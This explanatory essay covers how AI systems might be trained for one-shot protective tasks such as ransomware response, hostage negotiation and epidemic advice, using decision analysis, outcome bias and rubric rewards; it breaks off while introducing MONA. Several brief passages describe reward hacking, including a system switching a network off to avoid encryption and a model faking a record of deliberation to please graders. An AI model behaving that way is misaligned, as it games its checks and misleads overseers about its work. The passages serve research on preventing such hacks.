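# Training AI for protective tasks that happen once and cannot be rerun

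## What makes a task one-shot, irreversible and impossible to rerun?

A protective task is work that aims to prevent or limit harm, such as containing a cyberattack, talking an armed person out of a locked room or advising a government when a new disease appears. Many protective tasks are also one-shot, meaning that the particular situation occurs once and nobody can return it to its starting state, even if similar situations come up later. This complicates training an artificial intelligence (AI) system to help, because there is no second attempt to compare with the first. The methods behind much of the recent progress in language models, the text-producing systems on which AI assistants run, rely on such comparisons. They let a model attempt the same task many times, compare the results and make the better attempts more likely.

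How serious the obstacle is depends on the task, and three invented cases show the range.

At three on a Sunday morning, an alarm in a hospital network shows that a file server is encrypting its own documents, the usual sign of ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the owner pays). The intruder may still have access to other machines. The night team can unplug the server, disconnect the whole wing (which would take the laboratory's results offline), or watch for ten minutes to learn how far the intruder has got.

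A man with a handgun has locked himself in a bedroom with his brother after a family quarrel. A police negotiator is talking to him by phone. She can keep talking, let his mother speak to him, or advise her commander to send officers in.

In seven days, a country has found forty cases of an unfamiliar respiratory infection in two cities on the same railway line. The health minister wants advice by evening on whether to close schools, stop the trains or wait for better figures.

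### Four properties

"Unrepeatable" can refer to four different properties of a task: the starting state cannot be restored, the action cannot be undone, nobody sees what the other action would have led to, or people or adversaries react to what the decision-maker does. Each can occur without the others. A chess player cannot take back a move and faces an opponent who reacts, but the pieces can be reset for another game. Someone who decides against betting on a horse still sees whether it won, although that race cannot be rerun.

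| Case | Restoring the start | Undoing the action | Seeing the alternative | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital ransomware | Backups restore files, but not the lost hours | Easy after unplugging a server, impossible after wiping the only copy of a record | Partly, on a copy of the network | The intruder may hide or speed up |
| Barricaded man | Impossible | An apology may repair a clumsy sentence; nothing repairs a shot | Never | He responds to every sentence |
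| Epidemic advice | Impossible | Schools can reopen, but infections stay | Never, though other countries' choices allow a rough comparison | The public changes its habits on hearing the news |

Restoring something to its earlier state does not always undo the effects of changing it. Unplugging the server is reversible in that the night team can plug it back in within a minute, but by then the intruder may know that somebody is watching, and the team cannot undo that. Irreversibility is also a matter of degree: an action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects without unacceptable effort or loss. It is a property of the action more than of the case. In each of the three situations, at least one action leaves the other options open for a while, so waiting has value in itself.

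In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave software and research tasks one mark for each of sixteen kinds of "messiness" they showed. A task got a mark if an agent could not easily return to the start. It got another if a fairly weak professional had more than a 20% chance of making a mistake in the first half of the work that would permanently lower the achievable score, and another if the environment changed even while the agent did nothing. Each extra mark was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length alone predicted. That figure covers all sixteen kinds together, so it does not isolate the effect of irreversibility, and the researchers chose kinds they expected to trouble AI models. The tasks were also tidy by the standards of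 real work. They averaged 3.2 marks and none had more than eight, whereas writing a good research paper would earn between nine and fifteen.

### Unique cases and cases without precedent

For learning, whether cases of the same kind keep occurring matters more than whether each case is unique. Every barricade is unique, as is every hand of bridge.

Gonzalez's *Training Decisions from Experience with Decision-Making Games* presents a theory of how people learn to make decisions in emergencies. People remember each past case as a situation, a decision, and how good the decision turned out to be. In a new situation, they recall similar cases and combine the results to estimate the value of each action. If they remember nothing similar enough, they fall back on general rules of thumb. No two emergencies match exactly, so a past case is useful only to the extent that it resembles the new one,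 and disasters are so rare that most people have few similar cases to recall. Gonzalez's theory is about people, but a machine that learns from examples has the same limitation.

Ransomware attacks recur, and because intruders reuse tools and hospitals buy similar software, training a system on a thousand past intrusions probably covers most of the components of the next one. Barricade incidents also recur but vary more, because the man's history with his brother matters as much as any negotiation technique. The epidemic has a handful of precedents, each with a different pathogen and a different public.

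This difference limits what anyone can learn. Within a recurring class, a policy (the rule by which a system chooses its actions) has an average success rate. Each new case helps estimate that rate, and training on old cases can improve the odds in the next. A case with no precedent has no such rate to estimate. Advisers have to break the problem into parts that do have precedents, such as how many people a schoolchild meets in a day, and rely on a theory of how the parts fit together, which goes untested as a whole until the event.

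How many precedents a case has depends partly on how one describes it. "An outbreak of a new disease" has many, while "a virus that spreads before symptoms appear, in a country with these hospitals and this railway" has almost none. A narrower description leaves fewer cases to learn from, but they match better. Choosing between a broad and a narrow description requires a judgment about what drives the result, which can't be made from the records alone.

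### Why reinforcement learning suits code and mathematics

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. The system acts in an environment, which is whatever responds to its actions. The policy chooses those actions. In a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A rollout is one complete attempt, from starting state to end. Each rollout receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy so that rewards tend to rise.

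Haggling over a price is a convenient example because it is a conversation, like the one at the barricade, but its result is a number. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model as a buyer in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. The environment consisted of a second language model playing the seller and code that intercepted any offer to sell below the seller's secret cost. Each rollout was a whole conversation about one product, ending in a deal, a walk-out or a limit on turns. The reward for a deal was (B − P) / |B − C|, where B is the buyer's budget, P is the final price and C is the seller's cost. A buyer with a budget of $50 who settles at $35 when the seller's cost is $30 receives a reward of 0.75. Walking away gave a reward of 0, and an offer above the budget ended the conversation with a reward of −1. A bad conversation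 harmed nobody, and the researchers could immediately run the same sale again.

This kind of training requires a task to have a fixed starting state and a check at the end. For example, *UI-Mate* (2026), a system that operates computer programs through their screens, pairs every training task with a starting state and a small program that inspects the state of the computer afterwards. The program must return 0 on the untouched starting state, so that a model cannot earn the reward by doing nothing, and 1 on a correct completion. A separate step tests whether the program accurately reflects the instruction.

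Mathematics and code tasks meet these demands easily. Resetting a mathematics problem only requires showing the model the same text again, and resetting a programming task only requires a fresh copy of the files. A stored answer or a set of tests then checks the result. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, attributes the success of training on "verifiable rewards" in these two fields to this ease of automatic checking. It adds that although the reward has little noise, successes may be so rare that the model has trouble finding any to learn from.

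Group relative policy optimization, which the developers of DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1 used, shows most clearly how a model learns from reruns. The trainer takes several rollouts, or attempts, from the same starting point and scores each against the others. *Dr. MAS* (2026) defines this score as the rollout's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (their typical distance from the mean).

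If two of eight rollouts succeed with a reward of 1 and six fail with a reward of 0, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each success therefore scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the two successful rollouts more probable and that of the other six less probable, in proportion to the scores. If only one of the eight had succeeded, it would have scored about +2.65.

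If all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the comparison gives the trainer nothing to act on. The same happens with a single rollout, such as the negotiator's night with the barricaded man, because its reward is the mean of its group whether the attempt went well or badly.

Some training uses one rollout per problem at a time. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) sampled a single response to each of 1,024 prompts and compared its reward with a prediction from a critic, a second network that learns how well the policy usually does. The critic uses experience of other problems in place of further rollouts of the same problem. This helps only to the extent that the problems resemble one another, so it still depends on the task belonging to a recurring class. The training also still involved repetition, since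 each run made fifteen passes over the same 5,000 prompts.

### What a single case cannot show

Suppose the night team cuts off the hospital wing and the encryption stops. The effect of the decision is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the team only watched. Nobody can observe the second result, the counterfactual, because in any one case a team either acts or doesn't. In 1986, the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

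Holland described two ways around the problem. One is to assume that a case stays the same between trials, or that two cases are alike, as when someone tests a light switch by flicking it twice. The other is to estimate an average effect over many cases. Resettable software suits the first approach about as well as anything can, since eight rollouts from the same start are eight copies of one case. Simulators can extend this approach to physical and social tasks, but only as far as they resemble the real world in the ways that matter. In real protective work, we can mostly estimate only averages.

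Averages need numbers, and protective work seldom supplies them. Imagine that a police service ends 90% of its barricades without injury and that a new way of negotiating would raise this to 95%, which would halve the failures. The service wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and accepts the customary 5% risk of reporting a difference where none exists. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of cases needed under each method:

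n = (1.960 × √(2 × 0.925 × 0.075) + 0.842 × √(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.05))² / 0.05² ≈ 435

Here 0.925 is the average of the two success rates, 0.075 is the matching failure rate and 0.05 is the difference between the two methods. The service needs a total of 870 barricades, which would take more than four decades at twenty a year. This calculation assumes that methods are assigned at random, that cases do not affect one another and that neither method changes in the meantime. Larger differences take far fewer cases to detect, and about twenty per method are enough to tell a 50% success rate from a 90% one. A small record can therefore reveal a disastrous method but still be too small to distinguish between two good ones. AI testers have the same problem even when they can easily rerun tasks. Kwa and colleagues note that measuring success rates of 95% or more takes very large sets of tasks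 with almost no scoring errors.

Successful prevention is hard to count because it is hard to recognise. Suppose that out of a hundred alarms in hospital networks, five signal attacks that would cripple the hospital if nobody responded. A team that ignores every alarm still has ninety-five quiet nights, compared with a hundred for a flawless team. On those ninety-five nights, the only difference is that the flawless team may have taken a laboratory offline for nothing. When a quiet night follows a disconnection, either the team stopped an attack or there was no attack worth stopping, and the server logs may look alike in both cases. Similarly, if early closures work in an epidemic, few people fall ill, and the small number of deaths then looks like evidence that the closures were unnecessary.

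A reward computed from visible harm has the same problem. Even in a perfect simulator, eight rollouts that start from a harmless alarm would all end without harm, earn the same reward and so score zero. A trainer might reasonably subtract a penalty for disruption as well, but then most of the training signal favours doing nothing, and only the rare dangerous starts favour intervening. The trainer can correct for this by starting more rollouts from real dangers, but only in a simulator, where somebody has decided in advance which alarms are real. In the field, the trainer would also have to work out when a good result shows that the decision was good.

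### The dispute over easily checked tasks

Many researchers expect the difficulty of checking a task to affect how good AI becomes at it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* makes the strongest version of this claim, that how easily one can train AI to do a task is proportional to how easily one can verify the result. Wei lists five conditions for easy verification. People agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions by degree. The barricade meets the first condition, since everyone wants both brothers alive, but it does badly on speed, scale and noise. As evidence for the law, Wei cites the past decade's popular benchmarks (standard test sets for AI), which are easy to check and which AI has mostly solved. But Wei also observes that a benchmark that is hard to check is unlikely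 to become popular. The sample therefore contains few tasks that could have counted against the law.

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post on software engineering (SWE) from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a more specific estimate. It uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It estimates that this horizon is about twenty times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's mixture of tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about four. He reports that judgment in less straightforward situations is improving substantially more slowly. The factor of twenty is an informed guess based on his own trials and a few demonstrations.

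He attributes the gap to checking, which helps in two ways. Developers can train a model against the check, and the model can then write its own tests on the job and correct its mistakes until the tests pass. He suspects that checking on the job accounts for most of the gap. A negotiator can't work this way, because she can't try out a sentence on the man in the bedroom and take it back if it fails.

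A reply on LessWrong to *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* offers a different explanation for the same successes. It argues that AIs do well on these very large tasks partly because the tasks are easy to divide and hand out, and that this is the main reason for the longest ones. On that view, AI performance should be less impressive wherever a large team of people with little background knowledge would also struggle. AI could then take over some of the work of giving epidemic advice, such as assembling figures from many hospitals, but would have no special advantage in other parts, such as weighing those figures against one another by evening.

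Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that progress had sped up on three of four measures. "Reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, improved roughly two to three times faster than other models. This fits Wei's law, since training on checkable answers drove much of the progress in reasoning. But measures built from checkable tests cannot show whether AI's progress on uncheckable work fell behind. Epoch AI acknowledges this limit in *How close is AI to taking my job?*, which compares the field's habit of tracking what benchmarks easily measure to a search under the streetlight.

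METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's self-driving software, and found no domain in which time horizons clearly grew more slowly than exponentially. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but grew at a similar rate. Self-driving horizons doubled about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months for software and reasoning. Self-driving was also the only domain whose data came from outside a benchmark. One slow domain is weak evidence, since cars differ from chatbots in many ways, but METR warns that benchmark tasks are easy to score and therefore easy to improve on through reinforcement learning.

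The messiness ratings give the sceptics of the law better support. Kwa and colleagues found that, on tasks that take a person less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the tidier and the messier half. Models did worse on messy tasks but improved on them just as fast. However, all of those tasks were scored automatically, and very few penalised a single mistake. The result suggests that messiness alone does not stop progress, but it does not show what happens when automatic scoring is missing.

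A controlled experiment by Yin and colleagues comes closer to that question. They trained copies of one small model with the same algorithm and number of prompts, varying only the prompts and the reward. One copy was trained on mathematics problems, with a rule that checked the answer. Another was trained on open-ended conversation, with a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score whole responses without being given the correct answer. The conversation-trained copy scored about the same as the other on mathematics and science (46 against 45 on average) and on code (69 against 72), and much higher on conversation (70 against 47).

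So a model can improve a great deal without an answer key, even at mathematics, and practice on checkable problems did not carry over fully to conversation. Both findings count against a simple version of the law, but they offer limited reassurance about protective work. A language model judged the conversations, and the text contained everything relevant for both it and the reward model. People can say which of two chat responses they prefer as soon as they have read them, but they can't tell from reading a sentence whether it calmed the man with the handgun.

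An automatic check also does not guarantee that training rewards the right behavior. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, warns that a model can exploit a verifiable reward like any other, because passing the check is not the same as achieving the goal. A hospital system rewarded whenever no file becomes encrypted could earn a high reward by switching the network off and leaving it off.

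Part of the disagreement comes from treating "hard to check" as one kind of thing. The LessWrong post *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* compares this to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. One commenter on the post predicts that AI will take over tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than the rest. The hospital's problem is largely one of expense, because it could pay to build a copy of its network and see whether unplugging the server stops the spread. The ministry can wait some months and count the deaths, but only under the advice it followed. Neither money nor time would make a check possible for the barricade, because it would need the same man, in the same state of mind, to hear a different sentence.

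## When does a good result show that the decision was good?

Suppose the police negotiator keeps talking, and after six hours the man puts down his gun and both brothers walk out unhurt. Her commander will probably conclude that she chose well. He may be right, but the man might have given up no matter what she did, or something she said might have brought him close to firing. Decision analysts, who study how to choose under uncertainty, therefore rate every choice on both decision quality, which is how good the choice was given what the decider could have known at the time, and outcome quality, which is how good the result was, including any effect of luck.

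### What goes into a good decision

The Stanford engineer Ronald Howard gave decision analysis its name in 1964. According to Strategic Decisions Group's *The Clarity Test*, he based every decision on what the decider wants, can do and knows. Together these give each option an expected value (EV), which is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, added up over all the results:

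EV(option) = Σ P(result | option, information) × V(result)

Say that a night on which everyone survives is worth 1 and any other night 0. The negotiator has good grounds to believe that everyone survives 95% of the time if she keeps talking, and 80% of the time if officers go in. Talking then has an expected value of 0.95, and going in has 0.80. Advising the commander to go in is a mistake of size 0.15, even if everyone survives. The quality of the outcome is either 1 or 0, and nobody knows which until the night is over. Stanford Engineering reports that Howard held that nobody can rate a decision by the result that followed it.

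The formula takes the options, probabilities and values as given, but a decision-maker can get any of them wrong. *Closing the Decision Quality Gap* (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, 2024) lists six requirements: a suitable frame for the problem, creative alternatives, reliable information, clear values and trade-offs, sound reasoning, and commitment to action. At the barricade, the frame might be to free the brother or to get everyone out alive. The alternatives include letting the mother speak. The useful information includes whether the gun is loaded, and the values include how much risk to officers is acceptable for the brother's sake. Commitment means the commander actually holds his officers back while the negotiator talks.

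Spetzler and colleagues compare the six requirements to a chain that is no stronger than its weakest link. If the negotiator never thinks of the mother, careful probabilities for the other options can't make up for it.

They also say that a decider should stop when more effort would not be worth the time or expense. *Would You Know a Good Decision if You Saw One?*, written for petroleum engineers, more specifically considers an analysis complete when the analysts no longer expect refinements to change the recommended action. Asking the mother whether the gun is loaded is worthwhile because it takes a minute and could change the advice, but a psychiatric file that arrives tomorrow is not worth waiting for. Ignorance is therefore only sometimes an excuse, and a negotiator who skips the question about the gun has decided badly, even if her choice was the best given the little she knew.

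Either grade can be good while the other is bad:

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision:** keep talking to a man who is calming down | He surrenders after six hours | In the fifth hour his brother lunges for the gun and it goes off |
| **Poor decision:** send officers in without finding out where the brother is | The gun jams and nobody is hurt | The man shoots his brother as the door opens |

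Spetzler and colleagues give the example of a drunk driver who gets home safely, which belongs with the jammed gun. In 2021, criminals encrypted the Irish health service's computers and then handed over the key without being paid, and some of what happened there belongs with the jammed gun too. Someone who knows only the outcome of a case can find its column in the table, but has to guess from the outcome whether the decision was good, and so which row it belongs in.

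### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

People let the result sway their judgment of a decision even when they know exactly what the decider knew. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students fifteen descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a doctor decided to go ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would raise the man's life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), once in a version where the operation succeeded and once in a version where the man died. The two versions were well separated.

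Students rated the doctor's decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, the average gap was 0.70 points. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs and the failed version higher in 9%. Baron and Hershey called this outcome bias, which means judging the same decision as better or worse because of how it turned out. When they asked the last eight students whether results ought to count, seven said no, but those seven showed the bias too.

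A reader of a medical story may suspect that the doctor knew something that isn't in the story. Baron and Hershey removed that possibility by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel. They had 40 students rate decisions about the gambles from −30 to 30. Decisions to gamble scored 9.9 points higher when the gamble won. The outcome affected the ratings even when the person declined the gamble. Choosing a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

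In another experiment, 111 students said how willing they were to let a classmate choose between two decks of cards for them, where drawing a red card would win $20. One deck was ordinary and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the classmate tried the unknown deck, lost, switched to the ordinary deck and lost again. In another, the classmate won with the unknown deck, switched anyway and won again. The losing classmate made the better decision, because losing with an unknown deck is a reason to leave it and winning is a reason to stay. Yet of the 29 students who read about the loser, 12 became less willing to let the classmate choose and 3 became more willing. Of the 29 who read about the winner, 13 became more willing and 1 became less willing.

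*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, using an analysis plan published in advance. Each person read only one version. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the doctor had decided and 0.77 when the patient had. Both effects are large, but they come from one story. No group rated the decision before learning the result, so the study can't show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

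Only 44 of the participants said that the result should not count. Their ratings still differed by 0.64 standard deviations between good and bad results, so they were breaking their own standard, though this estimate is rough because the group was so small. Most of the other participants thought that results should count, which is a standard that decision analysts reject.

Hindsight bias leads people who know how something ended to overestimate how likely that ending was. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), students read about a little-known war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the probability of four possible endings. Those who read only the description gave a British victory a 34% chance. Those who also read that Britain had won gave it 57%. This was the largest of 24 such gaps, which were all in the same direction and averaged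 10.8 percentage points. When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they did not know the ending, the average gap was still 9.2 points.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat that last result and two failed ones. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians and a pooled estimate of 0.12. Many studies using other methods have found hindsight bias, but its size in Fischhoff's design is uncertain. Baron and Hershey's evidence for outcome bias does not depend on hindsight bias, because they told their students the probabilities.

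After a shooting, a reviewer can make both mistakes. Hindsight bias leads her to think that the man was always likely to fire. Outcome bias leads her to judge the negotiator more harshly even if she accepts that the risk was only 5%. Writing down a forecast beforehand guards against hindsight bias but not outcome bias. Memory is a poor substitute for a written forecast. Fischhoff describes students who forecast the events of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. For events they believed had happened, they later remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had. Hiding the result from the reviewer prevents both biases but also removes any real evidence the result contains.

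### When the result is evidence

Baron and Hershey designed their cases so that the judge knew everything the decider knew, and they did not argue that results are always irrelevant. Real reviewers seldom know that much. A reviewer who cannot see how somebody decided can reasonably infer something about the decision from its result.

Suppose that a reviewer knows only how the barricade ended. A sound choice saves everyone 95% of the time and a poor one 80% of the time, and before hearing the result she thinks that either is equally likely. Out of 1,000 such nights, 500 follow a sound choice and 475 of those end well. The other 500 follow a poor choice and 400 of those end well. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

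P(sound | good result) = 475 / (475 + 400) ≈ 54%

P(sound | bad result) = 25 / (25 + 100) = 20%

The good result barely changes her opinion, because most nights end well under either choice. She learns much more from the bad result, though one in five of the bad nights still followed a sound choice. This partly supports the custom, which Baron and Hershey mention, of holding inquiries into disasters but not into policies that turned out well. But if only the bad nights were investigated, 100 poor choices would be examined and the other 400, which ended well, would be missed.

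The more the reviewer already knows about the decision, the less the result should change her judgment of it. If she is 90% sure from recordings of the calls that the choice was sound, a good result raises this to 91% and a bad one lowers it to 69%. If the recordings make her certain, the result should not change her grade.

Graders should give weight to results when the decider knew things they don't. A negotiator, for example, may have heard a man's voice soften in a way that no transcript records. If her negotiations keep ending well, that is some evidence that she hears such things correctly. Baron and Hershey add that judging by results is especially useful when deciders have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. This applies to any grader, human or model, who has to rely on the decider's own account of the reasons.

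Results also deserve weight when there are many comparable cases. With the same figures, each good result multiplies the odds that a negotiator's usual approach is sound by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, and each bad one multiplies them by 0.05/0.20, or 0.25, so it takes about eight good nights to offset one bad one. Starting from even odds, the reviewer would need eighteen good nights in a row to be 95% sure, provided that the nights were independent and the negotiator worked the same way throughout. A negotiator with a sound approach has about a 40% chance of such a streak.

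People can also learn about the world from a result without judging the decision that led to it any differently. Fischhoff and Beyth describe drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue, and putting each ball back. If the first four draws give two of each color and the fifth is blue, the estimated share of blue should rise above 50%, but an even-odds bet on red before the fifth draw was still not a bad one. Similarly, if an intruder speeds up when the hospital unplugs a server, the night team should consider this more likely next time, but that doesn't make the first unplugging a mistake.

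A grader should therefore ignore the result when judging a single decision from a full record of what the decider knew and could have found out.

### When a single result becomes the reward

Reinforcement learning often uses the result as the reward, which works poorly when each case occurs once. Suppose a system that advises negotiators starts training by making the sound choice half the time. It receives a reward of 1 if everyone survives and 0 otherwise, and its average reward is 0.875. A critic (the network that predicts the usual reward) uses this average as the baseline, so the system scores +0.125 when everyone survives and −0.875 when someone dies.

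Poor choices end well 80% of the time, and each time the training makes them more likely. When a sound choice ends badly, the training makes it less likely, and that push is seven times as strong as the one in its favour after a good night. In a study cited by Aiyer and colleagues, Lefgren, Platt and Price found a similar reaction among basketball coaches, who were more likely to revise their strategy after a loss, even a narrow one from which they could learn almost nothing.

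Over enough cases, these errors cancel out. A sound choice scores 0.95 × 0.125 − 0.05 × 0.875 = +0.075 on average, and a poor one −0.075. Training on single results therefore favors sound choices on average, but the scores have a standard deviation of 0.33, more than four times the size of either average. A developer with a simulator can run thousands of nights, enough for luck to average out, but a police service with twenty barricades a year would mostly be training on luck.

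Looking at more cases helps less when the harm is rare. Suppose that wiping an infected hospital server without first checking for a second copy of its data saves an hour but, once in a thousand times, destroys records that take 5,000 hours to rebuild. On average, skipping the check loses five hours for every hour it saves. Yet the chance of seeing no loss in a sample of 100 wipes is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, and skipping the check would then seem only to save time. It takes about 3,000 wipes to have a 95% chance of seeing even one loss.

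Raising the penalty for lost data does not fix this, because the penalty has no effect if no loss occurs in the sample. If the sample of 100 does include a loss, the danger looks at least ten times as common as it is. The trainer has to learn of the danger some other way, such as from an engineer who knows how the backups work.

### Judging by what the decider could have known

Courts and hospitals also have to judge single cases, and several of their standards exclude hindsight. One is the standard for police force that the United States Supreme Court set out in *Graham v. Connor* (1989). Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, felt an insulin reaction coming on and went into a shop for orange juice, but he saw a long queue and hurried out. A police officer found this suspicious and stopped the car he was in. In the struggle that followed, Graham suffered injuries including a broken foot. The officers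 then learned that nothing had happened in the shop. The Court held that judges must assess force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene and allow for split-second decisions in tense situations, so Graham's innocence did not settle whether the force was unreasonable.

American company law has a similar standard, the business judgment rule. Courts in Delaware, where many large companies are registered, presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A shareholder who sues over a failed decision can't overcome that presumption by showing the loss alone. Directors can also be found at fault for a decision that turned out well. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), a board agreed to sell its company for $55 a share when the market price was about $38. The directors approved the sale in two hours, after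 a twenty-minute oral presentation, and the Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent.

In malpractice cases, courts usually ask whether the doctor acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have in the same circumstances. Hospitals also review cases internally, often at conferences on deaths and complications, so poor decisions that ended well tend to escape discussion. The reviewers also know what happened to the patient. In 1991, Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They rated the care appropriate about 30 percentage points less often when the injury was permanent. Evidently, a rule against hindsight does not remove its influence, even when trained professionals are judging their own field.

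A brief by the Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019) advises staff to consider, before giving feedback on a decision, what the person knew when they made it. It also suggests asking how the person would handle different scenarios, in case they are relying on a rule only because it worked before.

An Italian case shows how hard it can be to agree on what people could have known. In 2012, a court sentenced six scientists and a former government official to six years in prison for manslaughter after an earthquake killed about 300 people in L'Aquila. *Looking Backward and Forward* (Bernstein et al., 2016) treats the verdict as an example of hindsight bias, since the group could not have predicted the earthquake. The trial judge, however, had faulted them for assessing the risk superficially and reassuring the public, and someone could have noticed those failings beforehand. An appeal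 court overturned six of the seven convictions in 2014.

Critics say these standards excuse failure. A "reasonable" officer or doctor is largely a typical one, so if a whole profession is careless, its careless members meet the standard. A board can hire advisers and keep long minutes to create a record of deliberation. A court can also define the decision so narrowly that it excludes the real mistake. Some American courts used to look only at the moment when an officer felt threatened, ignoring whether the officer had created the danger. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), in which an officer jumped onto the doorsill of a car as it began to move and then shot the driver.

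Decision analysts can answer part of this criticism. Their definition of a good decision includes considering the right options and seeking worthwhile information, so an officer who walks into avoidable danger, or a board that never asks what its company is worth, has decided badly even if the last step looked reasonable. The definition doesn't help someone harmed by a sound decision. New Zealand handles compensation separately, paying people injured by medical treatment without requiring them to prove fault.

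An AI system trained on these standards would inherit their weaknesses. If its graders reward whatever a typical professional would have done, training gives it no incentive to do better. It may also learn to write a record of careful deliberation without deliberating, if the record is what graders reward.

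## Can the decision be graded without waiting for the result?

The hospital's bad night happens only once, but the hospital can save a record of everything its night team knew at 3:10 a.m. A trainer can show a model that record many times, ask what it would do, and compare the answers. This provides the repeated attempts that reinforcement learning needs, as long as someone can judge which answer is better without knowing what happened next.

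### Turning a decision into a reward

The developer first collects the log entries, messages and phone notes up to the moment of the decision and discards everything later. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (Atkinson, 2026) applies a strict form of this rule to software that advises university students. The software receives only entries dated on or before the day of the advice. The record should also include what the team could have found out in time, such as what the laboratory would have told them by phone.

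Next, she hides the result from the graders, along with anything that gives it away, such as a folder named "breach inquiry". The experts who write the criteria should not know the result either. From the frozen record alone, they write a rubric, which lists criteria for the action and for the reasoning behind it and gives each a weight. A grader, usually a language model, then marks each criterion as met or not. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the marks into a reward between 0 and 1:

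reward = (weights of good things done + weights of bad things avoided) / (sum of all weights)

The formula ignores the minus signs on the weights of bad things. An invented rubric for the hospital shows how it works:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnects the server that is encrypting files | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Checks other machines for the same signs | 3 | No | Yes |
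| Asks the laboratory what going offline would cost | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Wipes a machine before confirming that a second copy exists | −5 | No | Yes |

Both answers can be scored without knowing whether the hospital recovered. Answer A scores (5 + 2 + 5) / 15 = 0.80 and answer B scores (5 + 3 + 2) / 15 = 0.67, so training makes answers like A more likely.

The method grades one decision at a time. If the model disconnects a server that the real team left running, the record doesn't show how the intruder would have responded. To grade the next decision, the trainer needs another stored record or a simulator.

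Much of the experience with rubric-based rewards comes from medicine. HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health, each with its own criteria written by doctors. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) was an early paper on using rubric scores directly as the reward. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes training on 4,000 of the HealthBench conversations and testing on the other 1,000, with a language model as the grader. Mahmoud and colleagues note that researchers have also built rubric tests for law, finance, science and consulting. In all this work, the grader reads only the text, and nobody checks whether the advice helped.

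### Supervising each step of the reasoning

The idea of rewarding the reasoning as well as the result comes from mathematics. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained models on school word problems, giving feedback either on the final answer or on every step. The two kinds of feedback led to similar numbers of wrong answers. But some solutions reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, as when two errors cancel out, just as sending officers in blindly can turn out well because the gun jams. Feedback on steps made such solutions much rarer. Among solutions with a correct answer, the share containing a reasoning error fell to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the best earlier results.

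Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions to harder problems and trained a reward model on the labels. Given many attempted solutions to each problem, the model picked a correct one for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained only on final answers.

A step in a proof is valid or invalid whatever comes after it. But letting the mother speak to the man with the handgun is a good step only if it makes a peaceful ending more likely, so a grader has to predict its effect in order to score it.

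### Approval by foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a training method around such forecasts. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They designed it at Google DeepMind to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, and in particular hacks that take several steps to set up. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action *a* in situation *s* that maximises

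r(s, a) + expected sum of all later rewards

whereas MONA maximises

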